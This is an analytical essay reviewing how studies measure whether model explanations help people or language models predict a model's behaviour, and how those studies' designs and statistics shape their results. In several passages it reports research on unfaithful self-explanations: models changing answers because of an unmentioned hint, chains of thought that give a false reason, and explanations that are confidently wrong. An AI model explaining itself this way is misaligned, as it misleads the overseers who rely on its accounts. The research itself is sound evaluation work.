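Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* that people can learn a great deal about a model from examples without explanations. They asked 280 online workers to predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about photographs. Some predicted its exact answers, and others predicted whether it would be right. Each worker saw a single question asked about 100 images. On the last 50, people who had received no feedback predicted the exact answer 21.27% of the time,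 compared with 51.11% for people who had seen the model's actual answer after each of the first 50. Adding a chart of the model's confidence or a heatmap of the image regions it relied on made no significant difference, with or without feedback. Without a group that received feedback alone, the 30-point gain might have been attributed to the explanations. Hase and Bansal wrote that no earlier evaluation had compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained, but they seem to have overlooked this experiment.

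Their own baseline doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice. They attributed any improvement in the last round to the explanations, but by then participants had read the 16 examples twice and were answering each test item for the second time. Measuring the effect of practice would require another group to go through all four phases without explanations. Practice probably mattered little in this experiment, at least on the film reviews, where the average change over the five methods was under two points.

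The third safeguard keeps people from scoring well just by knowing the right answers. Someone who ignores the model and gives the true label for every review will match the model whenever it is right. The model is 81% accurate, so on randomly drawn reviews that person scores 81%, far better than the participants did, without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore chose items on which the model was right half of the time, which lowers that person's score to 50%. They used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so always answering "positive" also scores 50%. For the counterfactual test, they picked alterations that changed the model's output half of the time, so always answering "no change" scores 50% too.

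Balancing makes the model seem much worse to participants than it is, so Hase and Bansal told them about the balancing and checked that they understood it. The balanced score also differs from the accuracy people would have on ordinary inputs. Suppose participants predict the model correctly on 70% of the items it gets right and 40% of the items it gets wrong. Their balanced score is 55%, but on ordinary reviews, where the model is right 81% of the time, they would score 0.81 × 70% + 0.19 × 40%, or about 64%. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers calculate either figure.

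Other experiments have used different methods to keep people from relying on what they know about the right answers. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) used a task that people are bad at. People can tell fake hotel reviews from real ones only about 60% of the time, while one of the target models was right 89.8% of the time. If people answered with their own judgement, and their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would match the model on about 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of reviews. The group without explanations matched it on 57.1%, so they may have learned very little about the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues renamed the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people couldn't use what they knew about poisonous mushrooms. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 200 people predict the classification of artificial time series, which nobody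 knows anything about in advance.

It also helps to score participants' choices against both the model's prediction and the correct answer. In a test of explanations for a bird classifier, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) separately reports how often participants chose the class the model had predicted and how often they chose the true class. The two scores can differ when the model is wrong, because a participant can recognise the bird but fail to predict the model's mistake.

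Finally, Hase and Bansal made participants predict every item, whereas Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, let people answer "I don't know". They compared LIME with their own method, Anchors, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule, in a study of 26 students. After one explanation on the same kind of income data, people with Anchors attempted 43.1% of items and got all of those right, while people with LIME attempted 89.2% and got 68.3% of those right.

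People with Anchors were much more accurate on the items they attempted, but people with LIME made more correct predictions over all items, about 61% against 43%. If everyone had guessed on the items they skipped and been right half the time, Anchors would be ahead, with about 72% against 66%. The ranking depends on how people would have answered the skipped items, which can be measured directly by requiring an answer to every item. After a second explanation, people with LIME attempted more items on this dataset and got a larger share of them right, but on a dataset about re-arrest, people with Anchors were right far more often on the items they attempted (95.8% against 72.9%).

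Ribeiro and colleagues allowed participants to answer "I don't know" because, they argued, people hardly understand a model if they often think they know what it will do and turn out to be wrong. An experimenter can also address this concern by requiring a prediction and asking participants how confident they are. *Keeping Parts Honest* does this with a four-option scale. People who saw explanations from its proposed method were more confident on average when they were right (2.95) than when they were wrong (2.32).

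### What the tests found

Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods. The first two were LIME and Anchors. The third was a Prototype model, a neural classifier that explains its own predictions by showing the stored example most similar to the input, along with the features that mattered most for the match. The fourth, their Decision Boundary method, edits the input one word or value at a time until the prediction changes, and shows the steps. The fifth, Composite, combined the other four.

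The table below shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The first two results columns split the responses by dataset, and the last two split them by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** (p = .014) | +5.70 | +5.25 |
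| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** (p = .032) |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant at the 5% level. That is weak evidence, because the table contains 20 comparisons. Even if no explanation had helped anyone, we would expect about one to reach significance by chance (20 × 0.05 = 1).

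The two halves of the table also contain the same responses. LIME's 369 responses, for example, are divided by dataset in one half and by type of test in the other. A lucky run of answers therefore raises figures in both halves, so neither half independently supports the other. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, would require a p-value below .0025 for the whole table, or .005 for one half. Neither result comes close to either threshold. Slack and colleagues had applied a correction of this kind for 28 tests.

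The significant results are also less specific than the study's summary suggests. Hase and Bansal wrote that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual simulation on the income records, but its +11.25 is for the two tests combined. Prototype's +9.53 likewise combines the two datasets.

The results also don't show that the other explanations were useless, because there were only about four user tests for each combination of method and dataset. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on film reviews runs from roughly −9 to +11 points, so it includes a gain almost as large as the one on the income records. Hase and Bansal urged caution because the intervals were so wide.

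A later experiment gives some reason to doubt the LIME result. *MaNtLE* (2023) presents a method that explains classifiers in ordinary sentences, and tests it with a setup based on Hase and Bansal's, using the same income dataset. After reading LIME explanations, people's predictions improved in 15% of cases and got worse in 38%. With Anchors they improved in 19% and got worse in 31%, and with MaNtLE's sentences they improved in 46% and got worse in 19%. This was not an exact replication, and the developers had an interest in their own method doing well. Still, LIME made people's predictions worse more often than it improved them, which is odd if it reliably helps people predict models of this dataset.

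### Why good-looking explanations failed

Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed them why the system "thought what it did". If people could tell which explanations helped them, higher ratings should have been associated with more correct predictions in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal estimated that an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on the income records. A small positive relationship is possible, but the ratings did not show which explanations worked. The Composite had the second-highest average rating on the income records, 5.10, but improved accuracy there by only a third of a percentage point.

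In one test item, the original review was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events," which the model classified as positive. The model classified the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," as negative. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted this correctly after seeing explanations, and no explanation method improved on people's accuracy without explanations.

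The Anchors rule was that a review containing "bittersweet" would be positive. The altered review no longer contained the word, so the rule did not apply and participants could not tell from it what the model would predict. LIME's explanation was misleading. It listed five words, including the three that changed, but gave each a weight below 0.04, on top of a starting value of 0.91. Removing the three changed words leaves the total above 0.8, which points firmly to a positive prediction. The Decision Boundary method showed an edit that made the review negative, but it used "sappy" in place of "bittersweet", and participants could not tell whether "teary" would have the same effect. Prototype showed a review of another film and marked no words as important.

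These explanations described the original prediction but gave little idea of which changes would reverse it. Anchors gave a condition that was sufficient for a positive prediction, but participants needed to know whether it was also necessary.

The explanations did better on the review with the funny moment. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which were still there after the edit, and a negative weight to "sucks", which had become the similar word "bothers". Participants could reasonably conclude that the prediction would stay the same. With LIME or Prototype, 5 of 6 responses were correct, up from 3 of 6 before. But here the explanation only had to support the answer "no change", which is easier than revealing that a few new words will flip the output.

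### Memory and artificial edits

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples once the prediction phase began. The results are consistent with this. Averaged over the five methods, accuracy rose by about 6 points in the counterfactual test, where the explanation was on the screen, and by only 0.2 points in the forward test, where it was not. Memory may not be the only reason, since the explanation in the counterfactual test was also more relevant because it was about the input that had been altered.

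*Explain, Edit, and Understand* tried to reduce how much participants had to remember by giving them one test item after every two training items, instead of all the training first. During training, participants could also edit a review and see how the model's prediction and the highlighted words changed. They made about 7.5 edits per review, so each person saw the model's output on about 225 different texts. Explanations still did not improve their predictions. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the only obstacle, at least for highlighted words and for a task as hard as spotting fake reviews.

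Bin Rawshan and colleagues measured the effect of memory more directly in 2026. Each participant in their forward test predicted some items with the explanation on the screen and others without it. Participants saw the model's true output after every prediction, so they learned as they went. People who used decision trees were right 78.7% of the time on mushrooms when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they had to remember it. On wines, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. For people who used weights, seeing them made no significant difference. Rules seem harder to remember than a rough sense of which attributes matter.

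Showing the tree during the test brings back some of the leakage problem. Bin Rawshan and colleagues hid the tree's prediction and did not highlight the path through it, but the tree agreed with the model 90% of the time, so anyone who followed the branches correctly would have matched the model that often. The scores with the tree visible therefore measure how well people can apply a tree. The scores without it are not a true baseline, because the same people had seen the tree on other items. Comparing the two shows how much people forget, but measuring the total benefit of the explanation requires a group that never sees one.

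How people will use the explanation should determine whether it stays on the screen. A developer who checks predictions with the explanation open needs to be able to read it. A doctor who looks at a few explanations during training and then works without them has to remember what they showed.

Another difficulty is that the altered inputs, which Hase and Bansal made automatically, are often unnatural. For a film review, they generated 10,000 variants by replacing a few words, usually no more than five, with others of similar meaning. They then picked one at random from those with the output they needed. They admitted that no real review would contain phrases like "vibrant with devoid events". For an income record, they changed between one and three values at random, which could produce someone listed as both a husband and never married.

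They defended these inputs because the model will produce an output for any input, and they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour. This is reasonable for testing whether people understand the model everywhere. But most people who use a model care about the inputs it will actually receive, and a model may behave erratically on garbled text in ways that no short explanation could capture. The balancing makes this worse. If only 2% of a review's variants flip the prediction, participants will still see one of those variants half of the time, and an oddity of the wording may have caused the flip.

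### Testing a language model's explanations in the same way

Studies with people are hard to scale, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes how recent work has replaced human participants with language models. But experiments with people continue. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth adapted the before-and-after counterfactual test to a language model that explains itself, using GPT-4, a model from 2023. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then did the same with GPT-4's self-explanation in view. Hong and Roth instructed them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

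Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. No group repeated the task without explanations, so part of the small gain in accuracy could come from seeing the questions a second time.

Participants' written reasons help show when the explanations were useful. People did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant inferred that few students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition they had not covered, much as in the "bittersweet" example. Explanations also sometimes misled people. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that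 the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

People's accuracy before seeing explanations ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on how Hong and Roth had altered the question. When the follow-up was close to a paraphrase of the original, many people predicted correctly by assuming that GPT-4 would repeat its answer, so the explanation had little room to improve their accuracy.

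## Choosing the counterfactual inputs and scoring language-model explanations

An explanation can do little to improve predictions on inputs that nearly paraphrase the original, and it may be irrelevant to inputs that differ too much. The choice of altered inputs therefore limits how well any explanation can score, as does the rule for scoring predictions. Between 2023 and August 2026, researchers made these choices very differently and reached conflicting conclusions about whether language models' self-explanations help.

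### Questions written to fit the explanation

GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where pork is uncommon and a BLT contains bacon. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it was not. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's explanations of its own answers mislead readers in this way.

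They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write follow-up questions that a reader should be able to answer from the explanation. On StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, they collected ten follow-ups per explanation. Online workers then decided whether the original question, the answer and the explanation together implied an answer to each follow-up. A little over half of the follow-ups passed this test, and the rest were not counted.

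The first score, precision, is the share of the remaining follow-ups on which the model gave the answer that the reader inferred:

precision = matching answers / follow-ups with an inferable answer

If readers can infer an answer to six of ten follow-ups and the model gives that answer to five of them, precision is 5/6, or 83%. An explanation could reach perfect precision by implying answers only to near copies of the original question, so the second score, generality, measures how varied the follow-ups are:

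generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of follow-ups

One of the three similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the total number of distinct words across both. If two questions share two of their ten distinct words, their similarity is 0.2, and a set in which every pair has that similarity has a generality of 0.8 (1 − 0.2). The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" should have a higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork", because it applies to more kinds of question. But these measures compare wording, and differently worded questions can still test a single rule.

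On StrategyQA, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77% and GPT-4's 81% to 84%. On a second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer, precision was 85% to 93%, with GPT-4 used in place of human readers. Chains of thought were no more precise than post hoc explanations. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, with correlations of about 0.01 to 0.02.

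These models are long out of date, and the scores were hard to interpret even then, because nobody predicted the answers without seeing the explanations. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran one check by making a model argue for the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a very bad explanation. But the forced explanations also pointed readers to the opposite answer, so the drop doesn't show how much the reasons help prediction once a reader knows the answer.

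Some follow-up questions test the model's factual recall rather than its explanation. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from the 2023 study, in which a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird (2 grams) and a pea (1 gram) to conclude that the hummingbird is heavier. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation supplies the right method and the weight of the pea, but the predictor also has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. A predictor who uses the true figure, 1 gram, will guess that the model answers yes. If the model puts the weight at 2 grams, it will answer no, and the explanation will lose a point even though the answer is consistent with it.

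Yanda Chen and colleagues had considered this problem and told people to use their own knowledge for facts the explanation left out, because checking the model's answer on every missing fact would take too long. Even with that rule, people disagreed about which follow-up questions they could answer. After reading an explanation that compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, some thought it implied an answer to whether turtles outlive sharks, because the same method applies, while others thought it didn't, because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

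### Altered inputs from real records

Mayne and colleagues took their follow-ups from seven existing datasets instead of writing them. Three datasets are medical (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence), three cover employee turnover, income and bank marketing, and the last consists of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. For the first six, they sorted numbers such as age into ranges, described each record in a short paragraph, and paired it with another record that differed in at most two features. The dilemmas have no fixed list of features, so the researchers paired scenarios that differed only in the people involved. They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, for a total of 7,000.

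Real records keep the combinations of features plausible. The researchers also tried an earlier method that changes one concept at a time, and it produced a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and an executive who earned less than $3,000 a month. A model may react to the contradiction instead of the changed concept. Small differences between records also keep the second case close enough for the explanation to apply. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, explanations helped less as the maximum number of differing features rose from one to three to five.

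If two features change at once, though, we may not be able to tell which one affected the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced executive who was otherwise the same. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out something that mattered, but we can't tell from this pair which of the two it was.

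The pairing also does not control how often the model's answer changes. Hase and Bansal chose edits that changed the model's output half the time. Mayne and colleagues instead ensured that each group of similar records contained both true labels, such as patients with and without heart disease. The models' average accuracy on these datasets ranged from 39% to 68%, so balanced true labels are weak evidence that the models' answers were balanced.

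Another kind of edit adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its explanation is unfaithful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report in a plain-language summary of their work that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore such hints reliably and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model ignores the hint, its explanation has no reason to mention it, so the test can't show whether the explanation is faithful.

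### Normalising the gain

A predictor who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from an explanation, while one who is right 70% of the time can gain 30. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the most it could have been. If *a*₀ is accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ is accuracy with it, the largest possible gain is 1 − *a*₀, so

normalized simulatability gain = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

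A rise from 70% to 79% gives 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, and a rise from 90% to 93% gives 0.03/0.10 = 0.30. In both cases, the explanation reduced the predictor's errors by a net 30%. Out of 100 predictions, a rise from 70 to 79 correct could mean that the explanation fixed nine errors, or that it fixed fifteen and caused six new ones.

The score is 1 if the explanation makes predictions perfect, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes them worse. A high baseline also magnifies noise, because the divisor is small. A chance fluctuation of one percentage point in *a*₁ moves the score by about 0.03 when the baseline is 70% and by 0.10 when it is 90%. Similarly, a ten-point fall in accuracy gives a score of −1 from a baseline of 90%, but only −0.2 from a baseline of 50%. Readers therefore need both accuracies as well as the score.

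In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five language models made the predictions, with and without the explanation. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points averaged over the predictors, or 11.0% to 36.5% when normalized. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, scored lowest, but another small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored highest. Beyond a modest size, larger models did not reliably produce more helpful explanations.

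Normalizing can change which model ranks higher. Explanations from Gemini 3 Pro raised accuracy by 8.1 points and those from Gemini 3 Flash by 7.8. But the predictors' baseline accuracy was higher for Flash, so its normalized gain was larger (30.8%, compared with 28.4% for Pro).

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not score 1, because a model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question is partly unpredictable. The researchers estimated this limit by sampling two models repeatedly. A predictor that always chose the model's most common answer would have had a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

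The measured gain from explanations also depends on the baseline. When the researchers hid the original answer from the predictors in the no-explanation condition, Qwen 3 0.6B went from the lowest gain in its family to the highest. The model gave the same answer to almost every case in a dataset, so anyone who saw one answer could predict most of the others. With that baseline, the gain attributed to the explanation includes what predictors could have learned from the answer alone.

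### Explanations from other models

The explanations might have helped predictors without describing the target model's reasons. Without explanations, predictors expected the target model to change its answer too often. On pairs where it had kept its answer, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% of the time with it. Any text that argued for the original answer might have reduced these errors.

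Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family. Family averages for normalized gain ranged from 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and from 28.0% to 33.2% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations gave higher gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and each difference was statistically significant.

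In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5's cited low pay and a junior post for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual input, she had a higher degree and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed each model's new answer when given that model's explanation, and guessed wrong when given the other model's.

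Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. The result suggests that the explanations contain something specific to the model. But the substitutes produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, depending on the model family, so most of the benefit did not depend on who wrote the explanation. The explanations could still be true, because two models may judge heart disease by similar criteria, in which case either one's reasons describe both. The advantage of 2 to 4 points is a better measure of what is peculiar to one model than the whole gain.

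### When every predictor is wrong

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some of them make predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong when they have it. Among the ten models whose figures they list, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. The term is somewhat too strong because the definition doesn't require that any predictor was right without the explanation, so some of these cases may be hard pairs on which the explanation failed to help. A stricter test would count only pairs where the explanation changed most predictors from right to wrong.

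In one of these cases, a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 stayed on course when doing so killed four men, but swerved once the sexes were swapped. It had explained its first choice by saying that swerving would create a new danger for people outside the car, a reason that applies equally after the swap. Claude Opus 4.5 explained its first choice by the difference between action and inaction, and it also swerved after the swap.

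We would expect both changes from a model that favours saving women and doesn't mention it. But each model answered each version only once, so a random choice would sometimes produce the same pattern. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 described its choice as arbitrary, and a single answer cannot confirm or refute that. Asking for twenty answers to each version would show whether swapping the sexes reliably changes the choice.

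The dilemmas had the lowest normalized gain of the seven datasets, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For some models, explanations of moral choices were worse than none. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas. A model's overall average is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its explanations are in a particular field.

### Different edits to the same questions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth kept the explanations fixed and varied the edits to the questions. They altered StrategyQA questions in four ways they devised, and also had three language models write follow-ups using a prompt like the one from 2023. The table shows how often the target model's answer changed across all the follow-ups, and how accurately the 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. Each row of human results is based on 100 questions.

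| Follow-up | Example | Answers that changed | People without explanation | People with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed assumption | Would Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher? | 53% | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | "Is this animal a good pet?", with the fact that it is a large wild tiger | 35% | 76% | 82% |
| Substituted word | A cheetah outrunning a sports car instead of a car | 40% | 76% | 80% |
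| Weaker or stronger quantity | "Do some birds fly?" instead of "Do all birds fly?" | 40% | 82% | 84% |
| By GPT-3.5 | | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| By GPT-4 | | 53% | 46% | 47% |
| By Llama 3.3 | | 52% | 58% | 58% |

The differences between rows are too small to rank the edits by how much explanations help, since a six-point gain is only six more correct answers. The baselines differ far more. Where the answer changed on only 35% of follow-ups, a person could score about 65% by always predicting that it would stay the same. On changed assumptions, people did worse than guessing. GPT-4 evidently gave the answer they did not expect on most of those questions, and its explanations seldom corrected their predictions. Across all seven types of edit, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%.

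Language-model predictors seemed to benefit much more. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points on average with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the predictor, and by about 15 with the stronger GPT-4.1. But the baseline for GPT-3.5 Turbo looks wrong, because its accuracy without explanations averaged 0.405 on questions with added context, while random guessing on yes-or-no questions would give about 0.5.

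The main reason is that the language models were allowed to abstain and Hong and Roth counted every abstention as an error, whereas people always had to guess. Under that rule, accuracy is the share of questions the predictor answers multiplied by its accuracy on those. For GPT-4's chains of thought and the follow-ups by GPT-3.5, for example, the weaker predictor's results were:

| | Questions answered | Correct when answering | Reported accuracy | Accuracy with coin tosses for abstentions |
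|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 44.2% | 80.8% | 35.8% | 63.7% |
| With explanation | 77.2% | 85.4% | 65.9% | 77.3% |
| Gain | +33.0 | +4.6 | +30.1 | +13.6 |

If the predictor guessed at random instead of abstaining, the gain would be less than half of what was reported. This smaller gain is real, since the predictor answered many more questions and was slightly more accurate on them. The rest of the reported gain comes from the predictor abstaining less often. The same adjustment raises the odd baseline from 0.405 to about 0.58.

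Abstention doesn't fully explain the low accuracy. When the target model was Llama 3.3 and the follow-up added context, fewer than half of the answers GPT-3.5 Turbo gave without explanations were right. Some of the published figures are also impossible. For substituted words and GPT-4's post hoc explanations, the reported accuracy before explanations (35.8%) is higher than the share of questions answered (33.2%). This casts doubt on the finding that word substitution was among the most informative edits for the weaker predictor. An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by forcing the predictor to choose an answer or by asking it for a probability.

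### Highlighted evidence and written reasoning

A common set of follow-ups also lets researchers compare different kinds of explanation. In June 2026, the same two researchers did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using three small target models from 2024, GPT-5 mini as the predictor, and 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, so a model should decline to answer them.

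For feature attributions, they altered parts of the passage and measured the effect on the output. They then put the highest-scoring sentence or words into a template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, a language model rewrote the same evidence more fluently. The self-explanations were chains of thought and short post hoc justifications. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

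| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Post hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Rewritten evidence | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Top words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Single words gave the predictor almost no information, and more fluent wording removed most of the benefit of pointing to a sentence. The predictor already had the passage, so the sentence added no new text.

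The large gains from chains of thought partly reflect the choice of follow-ups, which were randomly chosen questions about the same passage rather than edits. The reasons for one answer may not bear on the next question, but a chain of thought can reveal how the model reads the passage and when it declines to answer. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted a date. The target model had noted in its chain of thought that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Given that chain of thought, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. But on a question about who was thought to have killed the ruler Tugh Temür, the chain of thought led GPT-5 mini to abandon a correct prediction and wrongly expect no answer.

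Much of this information was again not specific to one model. Llama's chains of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, about three quarters as much.

Which of the two kinds of self-explanation is more useful also depends on the task. When Mayne and colleagues compared them for the Qwen 3 models, the explanation in the final response was more useful than the chain of thought. The final explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722. The researchers had also explicitly asked the models to give the most important factors in the final response, and a predictor needs to know these when the next case differs in one or two factors. A chain of thought may be more useful when the next question is about something else in the same text.

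### Unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts

The results so far come from questions with a few possible answers or a passage to consult. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied model behaviour on ordinary user prompts and a smaller number of prompts for AI agents. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 explanations of a short piece of code. When the researchers' system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which does not change the calculation, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

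The researchers automated the search for such cases. They sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behaviour. It then tried between 5 and 15 edits to the prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each. The researchers turned these results into claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour. A claim was true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. They left out edits with effects in between, so that one random answer could not decide whether a claim was true. The false claims were also plausible, because the investigating model had chosen to test those edits.

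Predictors saw the original conversation and judged each claim, with or without the target model's explanation of its behaviour. The target models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, and the five predictors ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. At first, the explanations did not improve the predictors' accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both target models on tens of thousands of reports from earlier investigations, which listed the causes of a behaviour and the edits that had revealed them. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest less accurate.

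The researchers attributed the harm to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. Another of their tests supports this. They gave models prompts that contained a hint, then asked the models why they had answered as they did. The trained Qwen3-8B cited a user's stated opinion as the reason in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed its answer, and in 82% of the cases where it had not. It had learned to give the kind of reason that investigations often find, but not to recognize when that reason applied.

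Chains of thought could also miss the cause of a model's choice. When researchers asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its chain of thought, it gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

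Before judging a claim, Claude Opus 4.8 could consult one of three tools that read the target model's activations, but none improved its predictions for Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. One of the tools turns activations into text. This text usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but rarely connected them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, only 0.6% came with text that explicitly named one as the cause of the other.

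Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other, and each model predicted the effects on itself only as well as the other model did. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found may therefore not extend beyond the conditions in which they found it, though the two results are compatible because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from explaining an answer.

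### Why the results conflict

Both studies tested explanations from Qwen3-8B. These raised predictors' accuracy by 8.1 points in the January experiments of Mayne and colleagues but gave no gain in the August experiments of Karvonen and colleagues. The model ran without extended reasoning in the August study, which may explain some of the difference. But Mayne and colleagues found that giving two other models more reasoning had little effect on how useful their explanations were, so the results probably differ mostly because the tests did.

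Stronger predictors that didn't need help cannot alone explain why the untrained explanations had no benefit in the August study. Its weakest predictor, Gemma 3 12B, gained nothing from them, while the larger Gemma 3 27B gained 11.3 points in the January experiments.

The structure of the task is a more likely reason. A patient record has about ten features, all named in the prompt, and the target model had to list the most important ones. The altered record differs in one or two of those ten features, so the explanation is almost always at least somewhat relevant to the change. In an open-ended conversation, the cause of a response may be the name of a variable or the order of a list, which the model would not mention and the reader would not consider. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the conflict.

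They also chose cases where the model's behaviour was unexpected. When a model behaves for ordinary reasons, an ordinary explanation will often be right, as the success of substitute explanations in the January study suggests. Selecting for surprising behaviour removes many of those cases and leaves the ones where the obvious reason is wrong. The null result therefore applies to unusual behaviour and does not show that explanations of routine answers to open-ended prompts are useless.

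The predictors also started with different information. In the January study they saw only the target model's answer, usually a yes or a no, while in the August study they saw the whole conversation, including a full response that might already contain the model's reasons. An explanation that repeats those reasons adds nothing to what the August predictors had, but could add a good deal to what the January predictors had.

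The predictor's strength affects the size of a gain and sometimes its sign. Mayne and colleagues' three weaker predictors started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 to 12 points, while the two stronger ones started at 78% and 79% and gained about 5. Normalized gains differ less, at about a third for the weaker predictors and a little under a quarter for the stronger ones. The stronger ones made far fewer predictions, so some of the difference could come from the sample. In the August study, the same trained explanations would count as a success with one predictor and a failure with another. Averaging the two could hide both effects, so experimenters should report each predictor separately. These results don't show whether any of the predictors responds to an explanation as a person would.

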